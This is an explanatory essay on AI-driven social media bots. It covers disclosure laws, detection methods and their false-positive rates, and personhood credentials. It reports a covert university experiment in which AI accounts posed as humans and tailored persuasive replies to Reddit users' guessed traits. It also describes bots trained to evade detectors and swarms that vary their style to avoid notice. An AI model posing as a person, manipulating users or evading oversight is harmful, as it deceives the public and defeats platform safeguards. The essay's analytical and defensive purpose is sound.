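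Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires the provider of an AI system to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The provider is the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) expressly include AI bots on social networks. The duty applies even if there is no intent to deceive and no connection to a sale or an election.

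In other ways the EU rule is narrower than California's. It does not cover a simple script that reposts slogans, because that is not an AI system. It also does not cover replies that a model drafts if a person properly reviews and sends them. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the duty is four months old, so it has little enforcement history.

Most of the newer American laws concern chatbots that a business runs under its own name. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) require a notice whenever a chatbot used in trade could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. In Utah, a business must disclose an ordinary sales chatbot only if the customer asks, according to Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2025) protects a business from enforcement if it discloses the chatbot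 at the start of the conversation and throughout it.

Twelve states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve require disclosure, but only those of New York, California and Hawaii were in force in September. Washington's law will go furthest in 2027, when providers will have to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user. California's law lets individuals sue, as the National Law Review explains, so its enforcement depends less on a busy attorney general than that of the 2019 bot law.

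These laws may help a lonely teenager who starts to forget that an AI companion is software. They do much less for someone whose new Facebook friend is secretly a bot, because the bot's operator is already breaking the platform's rules and often the criminal law.

### What platforms look for

The DSA comes closest to imposing a general duty to find bots. Very large platforms must consider "automated exploitation" of their services in their yearly risk assessments, but the act sets no minimum for how many bots they must catch. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly because anyone could buy a "verified" badge without X meaningfully checking who held the account.

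In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) suggest that regulators could require platforms to monitor traffic continuously for unlikely patterns of coordination and to submit to public audits. They doubt that platforms will do enough voluntarily, since fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising. But they warn that a government could use a badly drafted mandate to punish platforms selectively.

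An account's behaviour is one source of evidence. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied 12,064 Reddit users active between 2015 and 2018. Reddit had linked 99 of them to Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts. About 25% of actions by the agency's accounts came within a minute of the same account's previous action, compared with 13% for other users. The agency's accounts also started far more threads and wrote fewer replies.

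The researchers trained some classifiers on what accounts did and another on what they wrote. After only three actions, the best behavioural classifier scored 91% on a measure that penalises both missed fakes and false alarms, while the text classifier scored 74%. With full histories, they scored 95% and 91%. People ran most of these accounts, years before modern language models, so the study is better evidence about paid staff working to a schedule than about current bots.

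Platforms also look for networks of accounts that post the same links or hashtags, or post at the same times, more often than chance would explain. This can catch networks whose individual accounts look normal. But protesters and football fans also post the same thing at the same time, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cautions that not all coordination is manipulation. A platform therefore needs other signs of deception before it acts.

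The text of posts is becoming less useful for detecting automated accounts. Older botnets copied and pasted messages, but a language model can write the same message in many ways. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of Telegram, judges that botnets using language models can easily avoid repeating content and posting simultaneously, and that software for recognising machine-written text is unreliable on short posts in several languages. Machine-written text also doesn't prove that an account is automated, because a person may use ChatGPT to write in a second language.

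Platforms can also check devices, internet addresses and phone numbers. A ring with 3,000 accounts needs 3,000 plausible-looking phones and connections, or software that imitates them, however well its model writes. Operators can get round these checks with racks of cheap phones and rented home internet connections, but this costs money. Outsiders rarely see device data, so there are few public tests of how well these checks work.

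Language models help defenders too. The survey *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors using them have gained up to nine percentage points on a standard test. It warns that overlap between training and test data can inflate such scores.

### Why an accurate test flags mostly people

Suppose that a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and that 2% of them are automated. A test is right 95% of the time, for bots and people alike. It flags

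0.95 × 20,000 = 19,000 bots

0.05 × 980,000 = 49,000 people

Of the 68,000 flagged accounts, 72% belong to people, so a platform that suspended them all would suspend more than two people for every bot.

This happens because people vastly outnumber bots, just as legitimate requests vastly outnumber the rare misuse that hosts' filters look for. For nine in ten flagged accounts to be bots, the test would have to catch the same share of bots while wrongly flagging no more than 0.2% of people.

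A platform can get much better results by testing groups of accounts where bots are common. If half of a batch of 1,000 suspicious new accounts are automated, the same test flags 475 bots and only 25 people. The platform can also ask flagged users to pass another check before suspending them. A second test with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would leave 18,050 bots and 2,450 people, so 12% of those flagged twice would be human. In practice the errors overlap, because someone who schedules posts through an app and sleeps at odd hours may well fail both tests.

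### Independent tests of bot detectors

For years, many researchers relied on Botometer, a tool that scored Twitter accounts for signs of automation. In a 2018 evaluation, it detected over 90% of the accounts in most collections of known bots, according to *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022). But a test on bots alone cannot measure how often the tool mistakes people for bots.

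In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) tested the bot-detection tool Botometer on accounts known to belong to people. In April 2018 it classified 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure was 0.4%, possibly because the developers had added those accounts to the training data. The tool still misclassified 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots. It also missed 61% of a collection of actual bots.

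Gallwitz and Kreil then repeated a study of German political parties' followers. Botometer flagged 270,572 of 521,991 accounts. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no automated account posing as a person to manipulate opinion. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) had reached a milder conclusion from 4,134 accounts, finding that the scores were imprecise, especially when the language changed. Headlines from that period about vast numbers of bots deserve little trust.

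La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) tested newer detectors against bots that adapt in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*. They used data from a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The software controlling the bots had learned by trial and error to spread opinions while avoiding an automatic detector. For five days, participants reported accounts they suspected were bots, although only 86 took an active part.

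| Method | Share of flagged accounts that were bots | Share of bots caught |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' reports, weighted by each person's accuracy | 67% | 51% |
| BotBuster, trained on older Twitter data | 56% | 60% |
| A language model (Mistral, 24 billion parameters) | 51% | 95% |
| RFS, trained on another old Twitter dataset | 51% | 100% |

RFS caught every bot by flagging every account. Since 51% of the flagged accounts were bots, about half the accounts in this comparison must have been bots, far more than on a normal platform. Judging by its figures, BotBuster flagged nearly half of the real people. On the platform with 2% bots, it would flag about 12,000 bots and 480,000 people.

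Retraining on the experiment's own accounts improved the detectors considerably, and combining the detectors with people's reports worked better than either alone. But a platform cannot retrain on a campaign's accounts before the campaign starts. Participants also never reported 38 of the 80 bots, and they got no better at spotting bots over the five days. Repeated reports were more informative, as six of the seven accounts that participants reported four times were bots.

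### AI comments on Reddit

The participants in that experiment knew to look for bots. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts among people who didn't know to look for them. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where users post an opinion and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

The team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. In one version, a model first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. Models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 wrote 16 possible replies, and another model picked the best. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content, and the account posted it after a delay, usually around 15 minutes, so that the response would not look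 suspiciously fast.

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. After dropping posts that users later deleted, the team had 478 left to analyse.

| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with the user's guessed characteristics | 18% |
| AI with only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Ordinary users | 3% |

The researchers say that no forum user ever suggested that AI might have written the comments. The persuasion figures need more caution, because a delta does not show that someone's opinion changed for long, and the comparison sets the best of 16 drafts against everything ordinary users wrote. Knowing the user's characteristics also made almost no difference.

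The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the university defended its approval of the study but said the lead researcher had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit said it had not known about the experiment and threatened legal action. The university then told 404 Media that the results would not be published.

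California's bot law would not have prohibited these comments, because the researchers were not selling anything or trying to influence an election. The EU's new rule might not cover similar comments either, since it exempts AI systems made solely for research and, in some circumstances, replies that a person reviews. A platform can ban undisclosed bots whatever their purpose, but it still has to find them, and a few dozen carefully supervised accounts are hard to detect because they leave few patterns.

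### From botnets to swarms

The Zurich researchers checked every comment, which limited how many they could post. Schroeder, Cha and their colleagues expect future operators to remove that limit. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal in different voices, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across platforms. One operator might run thousands of personas, test many versions of a message and spread whichever worked best.

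Older detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike, but members of a swarm could use different slang, pictures and posting times, and spend months joining ordinary conversations before promoting anything. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) finds that most existing detectors rely on language or other isolated features, and so have trouble telling real users from bots that use language models. *TeleTwin* cites a simulated botnet on which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy.

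The Science article acknowledges that the danger is partly a forecast. Researchers have documented botnets that use language models, but most measurements of AI-run campaigns still come from simulations. The simulations show that agents can coordinate and avoid some detectors, but they do not show that agents can change an election.

Influence campaigns are also limited by their reach. During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Almost no one saw the posts that OpenAI's investigators found from the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi. A swarm might be better at attracting followers, but it would still have to do so on platforms that can remove its accounts.

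Schroeder and colleagues therefore want detection to make manipulation more expensive rather than stop it entirely. They also want platforms to withhold advertising revenue from swarm content and publish audited figures on bot traffic. Both measures would reduce the profit from bots that platforms find late.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A platform could ask users to show that they are people instead of looking for bots. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposed a way to do this without revealing who the user is. Its 32 authors included staff of OpenAI and Microsoft.

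A government office, company or other trusted body would issue the credential. It would first check that the applicant is a real person who does not already have one, for instance by comparing an identity document or iris scan with its records. In one possible design, the applicant's phone would then create a secret number, which the issuer would sign without seeing.

When the person joins a platform, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the platform that the phone holds a validly signed secret without revealing the secret or the person's name. The phone also computes a pseudonym,

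pseudonym = H(secret, platform's name)

where H is a function that always gives the same result for the same inputs but is impractical to reverse. If the person tries to open a second account, the platform sees the same pseudonym and can refuse. Another platform would see a different one, so the two cannot use pseudonyms to match their records.

The platform learns only that an issuer it trusts has vouched for someone, and whether that person already has an account. It does not learn who or what writes the posts, so a credential holder could let a model write them all. But each person can have only one account, so the Zurich team would have needed a different person's credential for each of its accounts.

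This limit is only as good as the issuer's checks. If a platform accepts five issuers that do not compare records, one person can have five accounts. A hostile government could also issue credentials to thousands of people who do not exist, which could let a state-backed network like CopyCop get around the limit.

People can also sell their credentials. At $20 each, a group that wanted 10,000 accounts would pay $200,000, enough to stop much ordinary spam but not a well-funded campaign. Thieves could also copy the secret from a poorly secured phone and use up the victim's one account. Keeping the secret in a protected chip makes copying harder, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest rechecking holders from time to time, though each extra check burdens honest users.

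Many users would struggle to get a credential, because millions of people online have no identity documents and others will reasonably refuse an iris scan. If 3% of the 980,000 real people in the earlier example could not or would not get one, the platform would shut out 29,400 people to keep out 20,000 bots. Dissidents and whistleblowers would also have to trust that the issuer and the platform could not combine their records.

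These drawbacks make it hard to justify requiring a credential from every account. A platform could ask for one only from accounts that buy advertisements or send messages to hundreds of strangers, and accept other evidence from people who lack one. It could also offer a voluntary badge and let readers filter by it.

Legislators have already accepted a similar burden to protect children. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that under a New York law signed in October 2026, every user of a covered chatbot gets the child's version until proven an adult. An age check does not have to establish that each person has only one account, but it raises many of the same worries about privacy and exclusion.

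### AI agents that act for someone

Rules against bots should leave room for software that openly acts on a person's behalf, such as an agent that arranges a flat viewing or posts translated replies for someone who does not speak the language. Schroeder and colleagues think clearly disclosed tools like these could help more people take part in public life.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, such an agent must disclose both that it is AI and on whose behalf it acts. If its provider cannot predict whether it will interact with people, it must identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. Disclosing whom the agent acts for works well for the flat, because the landlord needs to know who wants to rent it, but not for an agent that posts for a whistleblower, whose safety depends on not being named.

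A personhood credential could show that one real person is responsible for the whistleblower's agent without revealing that person's name, although this might not satisfy the EU's rule as written. The platform could then label the account as automated and limit how many such accounts each person runs. Without a limit, one person with 1,000 honestly labelled agents could still drown out everyone else.

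### When nobody knows which model is behind an account

Rules on developers and hosts have little effect on a fraud ring once it runs downloaded weights on its own hardware. The ring can also leave out any marks that would identify its content as AI-generated.

Disclosure rules still apply to the ring, but it will ignore them. Article 50 does not cover a bare model, so a developer that publishes only weights has no duty to make bots identify themselves. The ring becomes the provider when it builds a bot from the weights and puts it into service. Enforcing the rule therefore still requires solving the original problem of finding the criminals.

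A platform can detect automated accounts without knowing which model runs them. If the ring switches from ChatGPT to Llama, it still has to open accounts, connect from somewhere and find an audience. Detectors that depend on writing style may fail after the switch, but evidence from devices, payments and networks of accounts should change much less. Personhood credentials would work the same with any model. This is the best argument for acting at the platform, because the ring cannot get thousands of accounts that people follow as easily as it can download a model.

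The argument has limits. Platforms cannot remove the websites that CopyCop runs itself, and finding bots does not stop someone from using a model privately to design a pathogen. Current detectors are also too inaccurate to justify automatic suspensions across a whole platform.

A sensible duty would therefore be based on measured results. A regulator could have researchers plant a known set of test bots on each large platform and record how many the platform finds, just as Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms. The regulator would also need to check a random sample of suspended accounts for real people, because if it counted only the bots caught, a platform could get a perfect score by flagging everyone, as RFS did.
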